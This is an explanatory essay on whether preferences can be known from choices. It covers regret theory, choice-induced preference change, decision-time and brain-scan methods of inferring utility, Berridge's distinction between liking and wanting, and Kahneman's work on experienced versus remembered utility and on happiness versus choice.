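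Theories of rational choice rely on preferences that no choice could show. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each either cooperate or defect. Each player most prefers to defect while the other cooperates, followed by mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and finally cooperating while the other defects. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so theory predicts that both defect. This explanation depends on how the players rank the four outcomes, but a player can only choose whether to cooperate or defect, which doesn't settle the outcome. Hausman notes that a vote similarly depends on who the voter wants to win, which no single voter decides.

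Savage's theory even requires you to rank gambles that nobody could offer. Schwarz describes one that would give you an apple if the thing in the bowl is real and a banana if it is wax. This gamble is well defined, but you can't get it by reaching for the apple or the banana. The theory includes such gambles because it uses your full ranking to fix your probabilities and utilities.

A defender of revealed preference can say that a preference is what someone would choose, even if she has never faced the choice. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, adopts a definition of this kind from economics textbooks but warns that it needs repair for people who are indifferent. The definition easily handles options that have not come up yet, but it is less helpful for games. An experimenter can offer a player a straight choice between the two sums of money at stake, but winning the larger sum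 by betraying a partner may be a different outcome from simply receiving it. It is also unclear what offer we should imagine for Maurice's impossible pair. Hausman adds that a hypothetical choice is not a choice. To predict that he would take toast over bran flakes, an observer must assume that he already has a disposition to take the toast if he believed he could have either, and he thinks a disposition that depends on a belief is itself a mental state.

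### When the offer changes the answer

Maurice would feel a coward at home only if he could have gone to the mountains. In his case the offer itself changes what an outcome is worth to him. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built a theory around this possibility in *Regret Theory* (1982). They start from what they call choiceless utility, which is the utility a person would get from an outcome that came to her without her choosing it. Losing £100 to a tax rise is unpleasant. Losing £100 on a horse is worse, because you could have kept your money in your pocket. In a simple form of their model, the utility of getting x when you could have had y is

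c(x) + R(c(x) - c(y))

Here c is choiceless utility, and R adds utility for rejoicing when x is the better of the two and subtracts it for regret when x is the worse. A person picks the option with the higher average sum.

In one example, tea, coffee and milk have choiceless utilities of 3, 2 and 1, and a die roll decides which drink each of three tickets brings.

| Roll | Ticket A | Ticket B | Ticket C |
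|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | milk | coffee | tea |
| 3 or 4 | coffee | tea | milk |
| 5 or 6 | tea | milk | coffee |

Each ticket gives an equal chance of each drink, so without regret you would be indifferent between them. Suppose regret subtracts 1 when you miss out on a drink one step better and 4 when you miss out on one two steps better, while rejoicing adds nothing. If you choose A over B, the three pairs of rolls are worth 1 - 1, 2 - 1 and 3, a total of 4. If you choose B over A, they are worth 2, 3 and 1 - 4, a total of 2. You therefore choose A over B, and by the same arithmetic you choose B over C and C over A.

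If your choices form a circle, an observer may conclude that you have no stable preferences, even though your choiceless utilities are consistently ordered. The observer can recover those utilities only by assuming something about how regret works. The difference between choices and choiceless utilities might matter for the man with pneumonia. He will get the antibiotics or not without having chosen, so it is hard to see why regret about a choice should count, yet it may well affect the answers of the healthy people who imagine deciding.

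Choosing might also change the preference itself. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate eight products, including a toaster and a desk lamp. He then let each woman choose one of two products to take home and asked her to rate all eight again. Ratings tended to rise for the chosen product and fall for the rejected one, especially when the two had started with similar ratings. This pattern did not appear among women who were given a product without choosing it. Brehm proposed that people feel uncomfortable about having given up something good and relieve the discomfort by thinking less of it. If he is right, an experimenter who offers a choice and then asks about preferences will find preferences that the experiment helped to create.

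M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that Brehm's design would produce this spread even if nobody's preferences changed. For example, suppose every woman rates the toaster and the lamp at 5, but the ratings are noisy. Half of the women actually like the toaster at 5.5 and the lamp at 4.5, and the other half like the lamp at 5.5 and the toaster at 4.5. Each woman chooses the product she actually prefers. When the women rate the products again, with fresh noise, the chosen product averages 5.5 and the rejected one 4.5. This gap of 1 appears without any change in preferences because the choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed.

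The comparison with gifts doesn't help, because an experimenter who hands out toasters will give them both to women who prefer toasters and to women who prefer lamps, so the averages stay at 5. Chen and Risen therefore had some people rate everything twice before they chose. The gap in ratings between the items people later chose and those they rejected still widened from the first rating to the second, and the choice cannot have caused this because it came after both ratings.

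Because of this artefact, Brehm's original design does not establish that choosing changes preferences, but it may still do so. *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled experiments designed to avoid the artefact and still found an effect. The effect is probably real, but we can't estimate its size from Brehm's figures.

### Behaviourists, mentalists and what they will look at

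How much this matters depends on what one takes a preference to be. In 2008 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended what they called "mindless economics". *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2016) summarises their view as holding that economists should test their theories only against choices, and that two theories that predict the same choices are the same theory. On this view, economists would not count as evidence a remark that the man with pneumonia once made to his daughter, or a scan of his brain. They also could not distinguish Maurice from Mauricette, whose preferences differ only over pairs that neither could ever face.

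Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps the idea that preferences are patterns in choice, but accepts that economists need to know what agents believe in order to describe the options. According to Beck, she requires the description to fit what the agent believes about her actions and to include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. Tony's choice is then described as Bella Napoli with Vesuvio closed, as he believes it is, and Vincent's as Bella Napoli with Vesuvio open. So Thoma can admit evidence about beliefs, including Tony's remark that Vesuvio is shut, while leaving out evidence about motives.

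It is doubtful that Thoma can keep the two apart. Beck objects to the second condition because the features that would change an agent's choice are exactly the ones the agent's preferences respond to. An economist would already need to know what moves the agent to describe the options properly. Schwarz finds the first condition unclear. Suppose you know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but you mix them up and pick up the petrol. "Taking water" and "taking petrol" seem to fit your beliefs about what is on offer, and on that description you prefer petrol. Thoma could answer that the description must match what you believe about each cup, but this still requires a good deal of knowledge about your mind.

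Dietrich and List take the opposite view, mentalism, on which preferences are real states of a person that help to explain her choices, as electrons help to explain what physicists observe. They see no reason to fix the evidence in advance. Archaeologists dig up pots to learn how people lived, and instruments have made visible much that earlier scientists could only guess at. Economists, they argue, may likewise use what people say, as well as physiological and neural data. (They do not think that economics will turn into brain science. A preference belongs to the mind, and a scan is at most evidence for it.)

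Behaviourists reply that their approach is simpler and more general because it makes no claims about what happens in people's heads. Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* bases this defence on the example of a woman who drinks coffee most mornings but tea before an important meeting, because coffee makes her nervous. Decision theory needs her to rank whole situations, such as coffee on a day with a meeting, and Beck reports Thoma's claim that people rarely form such detailed attitudes. Beck answers that a preference could be whatever process in her leads to these choices, conscious or not. He also considers an observer who sees her only on days without meetings. Those choices fit "she always prefers coffee" and "she prefers coffee unless she has a meeting" equally well. A mentalist can ask her about meetings straight away, while someone who accepts only choices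 as evidence has to wait until she has one.

Hausman is a mentalist about human preferences, and his account of them is the most demanding. He defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, which ranks alternatives by everything the person finds relevant to the choice, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. This ranking may still be hasty or badly informed. He accepts evidence beyond past choices, and thinks past votes help predict the next one only to the extent that they show what the voter wants from candidates.

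His definition also makes it harder to establish a preference from evidence other than choices. In his example, Jill can rank alternatives by how much she would enjoy them, or by how much they would help her uncle. Either ranking is partial, and matches her preference only if nothing else matters to her. Even a perfect reading of Jill's pleasure from Edgeworth's hedonimeter could therefore give the wrong preference, because she would give up some of that pleasure to help her uncle.

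## Decision times, brain activity and bodily reactions

People usually take longer to choose between two things when they like them about equally. Psychologists knew this pattern from questions with a right answer. For example, people take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, cite evidence that the pattern also holds for favourite colours, for gambles, and for choices between money now and money later. This is odd if people care only about the outcome, since a mistake matters least when the options are nearly equal. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest that the brain needs time to find out how two options differ, and needs longer when the difference is small. So if you hesitate for four seconds before choosing tea over coffee, the gap in utility is probably smaller than if you choose tea at once.

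### When the usual choice is not the preferred one

You may take tea on 80 mornings out of 100 even though coffee has the higher utility for you on average. Suppose that on eight mornings out of ten the utility of tea exceeds that of coffee by 1, and on the other two, perhaps after a bad night, the utility of coffee exceeds that of tea by 6. The average utility of tea minus that of coffee is then (8 × 1 - 2 × 6) / 10 = -0.4. The logistic formula excludes this case because it assumes symmetric noise, meaning that a disturbance of a given size is as likely to favour one drink as the other. Nobody can check that assumption by looking at choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that without some assumption about the noise, we can infer nothing about preferences from choice frequencies.

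Decision times can help. If the gap is large on the two coffee mornings, your decisions on those mornings should be quick. If they are slow, the gap must be small, and those two mornings can't outweigh all the mornings on which you wanted tea.

Let p be the probability of choosing x over y. Let F(x)(t) be the share of the x choices that take at most t seconds, and F(y)(t) the same for the y choices. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as much utility as y, whatever the shape of the noise, if

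F(y)(t) ≤ p / (1 - p) · F(x)(t) for every t

With p = 0.8, the factor on the right is 4. Over 100 mornings, the condition means that for every t, the coffee choices made within t seconds must not outnumber the tea choices made within t seconds. Suppose you make half of your 20 coffee choices and 15% of your 80 tea choices within one second. You then have 10 coffees and 12 teas, so the condition holds at one second. If only 10% of the tea choices were that fast, you would have 10 coffees and 8 teas, and the condition would fail.

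The proof requires only that larger gaps produce faster choices, and we don't need to know how much faster. A choice made within t seconds is therefore one where the gap was at least a certain size. So the condition means that, for any size of gap, tea leads by that much or more at least as often as coffee does. The average gap then can't favour coffee.

When p is one half, the factor is 1, and coffee choices have to be slower than tea choices throughout. When p is 0.9, the factor is 9, and coffee choices can be faster, as long as they aren't much faster. The condition can never favour the drink you choose less often, because both shares equal 1 when t is long enough, and the inequality then holds only if p is at least one half. Decision times can therefore give us reason not to conclude that you prefer what you usually choose, but they can't show on their own that you prefer the other drink.

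Anyone who accepts the logistic formula can use this condition without losing anything. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that data from any model with symmetric noise meet the condition, as do data from the standard psychological models of decision time. They also allow for extra noise in the times, as long as it doesn't systematically reverse the link between large gaps and fast choices. Other influences on speed are more worrying. For example, you may choose tea quickly only because it is at the front of the cupboard.

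### Ranking a pair that nobody offered

If the noise is symmetric, decision times can also rank two options that never appeared together. Say you choose tea over coffee 80% of the time and tea over milk 90% of the time. Symmetry implies that you prefer tea to both. To rank coffee and milk, we need to know which of them is closer to tea in utility.

Suppose you choose between tea and coffee 100 times, and on 20 of them the gap falls below zero and you take coffee. Because the noise is symmetric around the average gap, there should be another 20 choices on which the gap is more than twice its average. These are the fastest 20 of your 80 tea choices. So the 25th percentile of your tea times, which separates the fastest quarter from the rest, is how long you take when the gap is exactly twice its average. If you choose tea over milk 90 times out of 100, the equivalent choices are the fastest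 10 of those 90, which puts the cutoff at about the 11th percentile. In general, the percentile, written as a fraction, is (1 - p) / p, where p is the share of choices that go to tea.

Suppose the 25th percentile against coffee is 1.4 seconds and the 11th percentile against milk is 1.0 seconds. The slower time means a smaller gap, so coffee is closer to tea, and you prefer coffee to milk. If the two times were swapped, you would prefer milk to coffee, even though you choose tea over milk more often than over coffee. That could happen if your liking for coffee varied a lot from morning to morning. Comparing the average or median times could give the wrong answer, because these depend on how noisy each pair is.

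Economists often go beyond symmetry and assume that the noise has the same distribution for every pair. Choice frequencies alone are then enough to rank coffee above milk, and adding decision times lets an experimenter predict exactly how often you would choose coffee over milk. In 2018 Alós-Ferrer and colleagues knew of nobody who had used their percentiles on real data. A simple test is to offer the missing pair and check whether the predicted favourite is chosen more than half the time.

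### Estimating utilities from choices and times

Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, go from ranking options to estimating the parameters of a utility function. They score each decision as z = 1 if the person chooses the option on the left and z = -1 if she chooses the one on the right, and record the decision time t. Their estimates use the average of z divided by the average of t. Suppose tea is on the left, and you choose it 80% of the time and take 2 seconds on average to decide. The average of z is then 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6, and the ratio is 0.6 / 2 = 0.3.

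The drift diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains why this ratio matters. It treats a decision as a running tally of evidence that wobbles at random but drifts towards the better option, faster if the utility gap is larger. You choose tea when the tally reaches a threshold on one side and coffee when it reaches the threshold on the other. The tally's average final position equals the drift multiplied by the average time, so

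average z / average t = drift / threshold

If we ignore decision times, the model reduces to the logistic formula, and we can't separate how much people care from how carefully they choose. Decision times let us distinguish the two. Suppose Ben's drift is twice Ann's and his threshold is half as far away. Both choose tea 73% of the time, but Ann takes four times as long on average. This comparison still assumes that their tallies are equally noisy, and that the time spent reading the options and moving a hand is zero or can be subtracted.

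To estimate utilities, Echenique and colleagues try a value g for the ratio and give each decision the penalty t · g² / 2 - z · g. In the tea example, the average penalty is g² - 0.6g, which is smallest at g = 0.3, the true ratio. With many pairs of options, they let g depend on a utility function and look for the function with the smallest average penalty. The method assumes only that some function in the family they search gives the right ratios, and makes no assumption about the distribution of the noise.

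They applied it to an experiment by Amasino and colleagues in which people chose between amounts of money available at different times. For each person, they fitted a model to 100 choices and used it to predict 40 others. The model got 6% of these wrong on average, and did better than a model fitted to the choices alone. It also gave larger discount factors, so people looked more patient. Someone who values £100 next year at £90 today, for example, has a yearly discount factor of 0.9. Echenique and colleagues find these estimates more credible because the model predicts better. That is reasonable, though predicting choices of the same kind by the same people is a fairly easy test. They also report that 95% of the decision times fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. For a bell curve the figure should be about 68%, so the model probably overstated how much the times vary.

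### Brain scans before any choice

Decision times are only available if the person chooses something. *When Brain Beats Behavior*, a study of crowdfunding, has a similar limitation, because people were already deciding when their brain activity was measured. It reports that activity in two brain regions, before people could press a button, predicted which projects they would fund. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2013; journal version 2014), Smith, Bernheim and colleagues wanted to predict choices from the brain activity of people who were not choosing and did not expect to.

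The experimenters recruited 35 people and excluded eight who moved their heads too much. The remaining 27, who had not eaten for four hours, lay in a scanner and looked at pictures of 100 snacks, each shown three times for 2.75 seconds. The scanner measured blood oxygen, which rises with nearby brain activity. The participants knew that they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the snacks afterwards, but not that they would get to choose. Outside the scanner, the experimenters gave them a series of choices between two snacks, and one of these choices might determine what they ate. The experimenters then asked how much they liked each snack.

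For 17 of the participants, each snack appeared in exactly one of 50 pairs. Smith and colleagues fitted a separate logistic model to each person, using differences in brain activity in place of differences in utility. They fitted it to 48 pairs, used it to predict the other two, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every pair. The scanner divides the brain's grey matter into about 45,000 small cubes, and with so many, the activity in some will match 48 choices by chance. They therefore used a statistical penalty that gives most cubes a weight of zero, which left about 21 on average.

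The models predicted 61.3% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accuracy for individuals ranged from 44% to 76%. For nine of the 17 people, the predictions were significantly better than chance and 68% were correct. For the other eight, 54% were correct, and the predicted probabilities had no visible relation to what people chose. Among the first nine, when the predicted probability of a choice was 10 percentage points higher, the prediction was correct about 8 points more often. That is encouraging, but Smith and colleagues selected these nine because the predictions had worked for them. They could not find out why the predictions failed for the other eight, since attention, strength of preference and head movement did not explain the difference.

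The results from the other ten participants, who went first, show why each snack should appear only once. These participants chose from 200 random pairs, so the same snacks kept recurring, and the models seemed to be right well over 80% of the time. Smith and colleagues thought this was too good to be true. Suppose someone picks crisps over nuts and nuts over raisins. Among 45,000 cubes, one will happen to respond only to crisps and another only to raisins. A model can give the first a high weight and the second a low one, and correctly predict that the person will pick crisps over raisins, without having found anything in the brain that reflects value. It can't do this when both snacks in each test pair are new to it.

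Smith and colleagues also averaged the brain activity of all 27 people and predicted whether the group's average liking for a new snack would be above or below the median, and they were right 73% of the time. Then they fitted the model to 14 people and applied it to the other 13, repeating this for 200 random splits. For new snacks and new people, the model was right 60.3% of the time, although its own probabilities implied an accuracy of 79.7%. They did not try to predict the individual choices of new people. The man with pneumonia would need that kind of prediction, since nobody can now collect choices from him to fit a model. He would also have to understand the options while he was in the scanner.

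Other attempts have done worse. In a study of speed dating, *The role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in automatic formation of impression*, participants looked at faces while in a brain scanner and later met the people shown. What participants had said about the faces predicted whom they chose, but activity in the two brain regions most often linked to value did not.

### Why the predictions are weak

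The scanner may be a large part of the problem. *Neural Random Utility* (Webb, Levy and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which 12 people looked at 20 items, including CDs and lottery tickets, in a scanner. They then chose between all 190 pairs, twice each. The original analysis simply predicted that a person would choose whichever item had produced more activity in the selected brain region, and was right 56% of the time.

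Webb and colleagues found that the size of the difference in activity also matters. When the difference was larger, people were more likely to choose the item with more activity, and less likely to change their minds when they saw the pair again. This is some evidence that the signal is cardinal, but the signal is very noisy. Measurement error makes the link between activity and choice look weaker than it is, because many pairs with a large recorded difference really have a small one. They could estimate this error because each person saw each pair twice, and the error in the scan is the same both times, while the noise in choosing is new each time. People switched in only 9.3% of pairs, so if someone chooses the item with the weaker signal in many pairs, and usually does so both times, the likely cause is measurement error.

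They estimated that measurement error accounted for over 95% of the variance in the model, which they call an upper bound because the method tends to overstate the error. Correcting for the error made the link between brain activity and choice about five times as steep, but the model still greatly underestimated how strongly people preferred lottery tickets with larger prizes. Each ticket gave an even chance of winning a prize, which ranged from $10 to $30 across tickets, and people always chose a ticket with a larger prize over the $10 one. Using activity in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, the uncorrected model predicted that a larger prize would raise demand by 5%, and the corrected model predicted roughly 20%.

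A correction of this kind can make the model's probabilities more accurate, but it can't recover information that the scan didn't capture on a particular occasion. Webb and colleagues correctly predicted 58 to 60% of choices from brain activity alone, depending on how they scored the predictions, and about 65% from only the item's price and average star rating on Amazon. Using all three raised this to about 70%. So the scans contained some information about the individual that the public information lacked, though they were less predictive on their own.

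A brain signal may match people's choices without measuring utility on a single scale. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* tested this with pairs of milkshakes. If you like a large chocolate shake with a small vanilla one exactly as much as two medium shakes, a brain signal for utility should be equally strong for both pairs, and stronger for any pair you like better. Scans showed this pattern in the striatum, the midbrain and part of the frontal cortex. But when people bid money for the milkshakes, the value of their bids matched activity in different regions. Which region seems to measure utility may therefore depend on the task.

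### Liking a taste and working to get it

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues study rats' bodily reactions to tastes, which can be observed without a scanner or a statistical model. They trickle a solution into a rat's mouth through a small tube, so the rat doesn't have to choose it or do anything to get it. Rats lick their lips and paws when the solution is sweet, and gape and shake their heads when it is bitter. Human babies make similar faces. The same chemical can produce either reaction. A rat that badly lacks salt licks its lips at a salt solution that it would otherwise gape at, and a rat that once fell ill after drinking something sweet will gape at the same taste.

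In the 1980s many scientists thought that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced the pleasure of food. This seemed to explain why rats without it starve next to a full bowl. In 1989 Berridge and colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine cells in the relevant pathways and gave the rats sugar through a tube. The rats licked their lips as much as ever. They seemed to like the taste but would no longer do anything to get it.

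Other experiments increased wanting without increasing liking. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used electrodes to make rats eat, and found that the current did not make their reactions to sugar more positive. If anything, the rats gaped more. In 2003 Susana Peciña and colleagues tested mice bred to have extra dopamine. These mice ran to a sweet reward more directly than ordinary mice and were harder to distract, but did not lick their lips more when they tasted sugar.

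Berridge calls the two processes "liking" and "wanting", and keeps the quotation marks because neither requires a conscious feeling. Rats still lick their lips at sugar after a surgeon has disconnected their upper brain, so the reaction alone doesn't prove that they enjoy it. The two processes usually occur together, and then it matters little which one a signal measures. But when they diverge, we have to say which one we mean by utility.

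An economist who defines utility by choice would have to identify it with wanting. On that view, the rats without dopamine no longer prefer sugar to nothing, and the rats with the electrodes prefer food that makes them gape. Edgeworth would have identified utility with liking, because his hedonimeter was supposed to measure pleasure. If a preference is a ranking of outcomes, neither wanting nor liking quite matches it. Wanting can attach to things that are not outcomes. Rats often approach and nibble a metal lever that signals sugar, even when touching it doesn't affect whether the sugar comes, and it would be strange to infer that they rank nibbling the lever highly. Liking covers only the pleasure in an outcome, but people can rank outcomes on other grounds, as Hausman's Jill does when she gives up pleasure to help her uncle.

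So if a rat licks its lips but won't walk to the bowl, the licking is evidence that the food is good for it, or at least pleasant, but a poor predictor of what the rat will do. The licking should count in deciding how to feed the rat, but not in predicting how much it will eat.

Recordings from single brain cells raise the same question. *Reward activity in ventral pallidum tracks satiety-sensitive preference and drives choice behavior* reports that the activity of certain cells in a small region of the rat brain yielded estimates of preference that closely matched the rats' choices between two rewards, including the point at which the rats became indifferent. Berridge's group has found that drugs injected into the same region can strengthen liking reactions. Agreement with choice can't show whether the cells responded to how much the rats liked the rewards or how much they wanted them.

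### Can a signal fitted to choices correct them?

Smith and colleagues chose the weights in their models to reproduce what people had picked, which suggests an objection to using such a signal as a check on choice. We learn nothing new if the signal agrees with a choice, and if it disagrees, the researcher treats this as an error in the model and adjusts the weights. For example, if a shopper takes bananas because she thinks all the apples are wax, a model fitted to her choices will learn to predict bananas.

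Smith and colleagues answer a related objection, that nobody can verify predictions about choices that never take place. They reply that economists often extrapolate, and that if a relationship holds across a broad enough range of cases, we can be reasonably confident that it will hold in the next one. This defends using the method to predict choices, which was their purpose, but the method doesn't correct mistakes in the choices it predicts.

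Their own experiment illustrates a better reply. When two snacks appeared side by side, people took the one on the left 53% of the time. The experimenters had assigned the sides at random, so this bias had nothing to do with taste. The scans were also over before anyone saw a pair, so the brain data couldn't predict which snack would be on the left. A model fitted to these data therefore can't learn the bias. If someone takes the nuts only because they are on the left, and the model predicts crisps, the model is right about which snack that person likes better, even though it learned from choices that contained the bias.

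More generally, a model fitted to predict choices from a signal reproduces a bias in those choices only if the bias is related to the signal. Other errors in the choices are noise that averages out with enough choices. In principle, the model can therefore identify the better of two snacks more reliably than the individual choices it was fitted to, but models based on current brain scans are far from doing so.

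Researchers can also decide which choices to fit the signal to. They could fit it to unhurried choices between familiar foods, then apply it to choices made in a rush or on bad information. If several different signals then indicated that a rejected option was better, that would be a reason to doubt the choice. Thermometers came to be trusted over touch in a similar way. Early ones had to match touch in obvious cases, such as reading higher in a fire than in snow. People later trusted them even where touch suggested otherwise. A deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, but different thermometers show that its temperature stays much the same.

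Webb and colleagues describe a more direct way to find mistakes. They distinguish noise in how the brain values the options from noise that arises later, when it compares the values and starts a movement. If you usually prefer coffee but take tea this morning, that is a mistake only if your brain valued coffee more when you chose. Measuring both stages would show whether it did. Their data could not separate the two, but studies of perception, where there is a right answer, suggest that less than 10% of the variability arises in the later stage. If the same holds for preferences, most variation in people's choices reflects changes in value, and there are few mistakes of this kind to correct.

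The taste reactions show that a signal doesn't have to be fitted to choices. Berridge's group interpreted lip-licking from which tastes produce it and how hunger and illness change it, so when the rats' facial reactions didn't match their behaviour, the group had no reason to adjust the measure. But even this interpretation began with ordinary cases, in which animals lick their lips at food they also seek out.

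The objection still applies when the same influence affects both the signal and the choice. In 2008 Hilke Plassmann and colleagues gave people the same wine with different price labels. People said they enjoyed it more when the label showed a higher price, and activity in a brain region linked to pleasure also rose. A model fitted to that region would give the wine a higher value when it had the expensive label, just as a shopper might. The label may have misled people, or it may have actually made the wine more enjoyable, and another scan of the same region can't show which. A researcher who wants to use scans to correct choices about wine must therefore first decide whether to trust choices made with the label in view.

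## What people say: ratings, happiness reports and hypothetical answers

Asking people what they want or how they feel is cheaper than scanning their brains, and it covers outcomes that no experimenter could offer. But similar questions can call for different kinds of answer. A patient who says her pain is 6 out of 10 while having a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube) reports a present feeling. If she says a month later that the procedure was awful, she gives a remembered evaluation, which depends on what she remembers and how she weighs it. If a researcher asks whether she would rather have another colonoscopy or a barium enema (an X-ray examination), and she will get neither, her answer is a hypothetical choice. A rating places something on a scale and need not be about an experience or a choice. She can rate how much she likes crisps without eating or buying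 any. Users also rate a chatbot's answers for its developer.

### Adding up moments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought economists had given up on Bentham's pleasures and pains too quickly. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes experienced utility, which is how good or bad an outcome feels, from decision utility, which is the weight it has in someone's choices. Its example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between them. The toasters have equal decision utility for him, but he would suffer less if he always used the good one.

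To measure experienced utility, they start with instant utility, the pleasure or distress of a single moment. People can report it as they go along, for example by turning a knob, and researchers can supplement the reports with physiological measurements. The total utility of a longer experience then depends on its moments. Kahneman and his co-authors make three main assumptions about how:

- Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, doesn't change the total.
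- Making a moment better never makes the total worse.
- Replacing one period with a better one improves the total, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that, given some technical conditions, a ranking of experiences meets these assumptions exactly when it orders them by

sum over all moments of v(instant utility) × length of the moment

where v is a function that never decreases and is zero for a neutral moment. The reports need only be ordinal, apart from a meaningful zero, because durations can supply the sizes of the gaps. If two minutes at pain level 4 are exactly as bad as one minute at level 8, then v puts level 8 twice as far below zero as level 4. If it takes five minutes at level 4 to match one at level 8, then it is five times as far. Skyrms and Narens use durations in a similar way. The theorem doesn't tell us who is to judge that the two experiences are equally bad, though.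 If the reports are already cardinal, no v is needed, and the total is simply the area under the curve, as Edgeworth imagined.

The third assumption seems to conflict with the fact that whether you would enjoy a long walk more than a book this afternoon depends on whether you spent the morning playing tennis. Kahneman and colleagues answer that the tennis affects how the walk feels, so reports made during the walk already reflect that. This answer preserves the assumption, but it is a lot to require that a single number capture boredom, tiredness, dread and anything else that makes the moment better or worse, and mean the same thing each time. They concede that the scale is unlikely to stay constant between babyhood and adulthood.

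The order of the moments also makes no difference to the total. A holiday that starts badly and ends well is as good as the same holiday in reverse, unless the order changes how people feel at the time. Kahneman and his co-authors say that deciding when experience is the right thing to measure requires a separate value judgment, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters in life.

### The cold-water experiment

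People's later judgment of an experience differs from the sum of what they felt at each moment. Kahneman and his co-authors describe a study in which patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy and later judged the whole procedure. The average of the worst report and the final one predicted the later judgment fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but duration had a correlation of only 0.03 with the later judgment.

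Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether this way of remembering could make people choose more pain. In the short trial, each of 32 male students held one hand in moderately painful 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the experimenters secretly warmed the water to about 15°C. Half the students had the long trial first. During both trials, they turned a knob to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The experimenters then let each student choose which trial to repeat, but never ran the repeat.

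Of the 32 students, 22 (69%) chose the long trial. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose it, compared with only five of the 11 who felt little or no relief. In a second experiment without the knob, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

The 21 students who felt relief reported an average discomfort of 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If we average the worst and final moments, the short trial scores 8.5 and the long one about 6.5, so the long one seems better. But if we add up the discomfort at every moment, the long trial is worse. The last 30 seconds added about 30 × 6.5, or 195, to the total, if we take the knob readings at face value and assume that discomfort fell steadily.

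The first two assumptions about total utility imply that the long trial was not the better experience. Adding thirty neutral seconds to the short trial would leave its total unchanged. Making those seconds painful turns the short trial into the long one and can't improve the total. The students who chose the long trial may have been mistaken, but one could still defend their choice as an unusual preference by saying that they cared about more than the experience and were willing to suffer a little for a better memory.

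The evidence is against this. Kahneman and colleagues report that no student mentioned any advantage of the long trial that would make up for the extra pain. According to the 1997 paper, all the students took their hands out quickly once they could, and the relief was more intense after the short trial. When other people compared descriptions of a long and a short trial, they almost always picked the short one.

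The students also seem to have had a false belief. After choosing, they said on average that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall, although it contained all the discomfort of the short trial and more. Given that belief, their choice fits an ordinary preference for less pain, though the choice may have influenced what they said. Many knew that the long trial had lasted longer but didn't use this knowledge, and one muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense."

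An observer who saw only their choices would conclude that they preferred the long trial, and a consistency test wouldn't help. In a similar experiment with unpleasant noises, people kept preferring the longer noise over ten decisions.

Choosing more pain may not always be a mistake, however. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute in half of them, without telling them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but these patients remembered the procedure as less bad. If a better memory makes a patient more willing to return for a later examination, she might have good reason to choose the extra minute even if she knows exactly what it involves. Kahneman and colleagues expected that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain for the sake of a memory, but that most who had tried both versions would rather repeat the longer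 one. They leave open which preference a doctor should follow.

### Expecting to be happy and choosing something else

People choosing between new jobs or cities can't rely on memory and have to predict how they will feel. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) argue that these predictions are systematically wrong, because people underestimate how much they will get used to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. They suggest measuring experience itself with the day reconstruction method, in which people go through the previous day episode by episode and report how they felt. But even someone who predicts her happiness perfectly might not choose the option that would make her happier.

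Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, compared what people say they would choose with what they think would make them happier. The 2,699 respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. In one scenario, one job pays $80,000 and allows 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while another pays $140,000 but allows only 6. Most respondents said which option they would choose and also which would make them happier or more satisfied with life. The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, but agreement ranged from well below 50% to above 95% depending on the scenario, the wording and the group of respondents.

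The disagreements were systematic. In all seven scenarios that set money against something else, money counted for more in people's choices than in their predictions of happiness. Among Cornell students who expected the two jobs to differ in happiness, 23% thought they would be happier in the job that allowed more sleep but would choose the one that paid more, and only 1% said the reverse. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5% gave conflicting answers.

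Benjamin and colleagues also asked the students to compare the options on 11 other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone accounted for 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other aspects raised this only to 41%. The aspects that mattered most after the student's own happiness were a sense of purpose, control over one's life, the family's happiness and social status. The other aspects mattered more in some decisions that students regard as important. When students chose between following a passion and a more practical career, predicted happiness accounted for 24% of the variation, and all the aspects together accounted for 37%.

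Only 7% of the students said that any of these conflicts in their own answers were mistakes, although 23% thought they might regret one. Part of the gap may come from asking the same people both questions, which can suggest that the answers should differ. When separate groups answered one question each, the average gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting to be happier with it was about two thirds as large.

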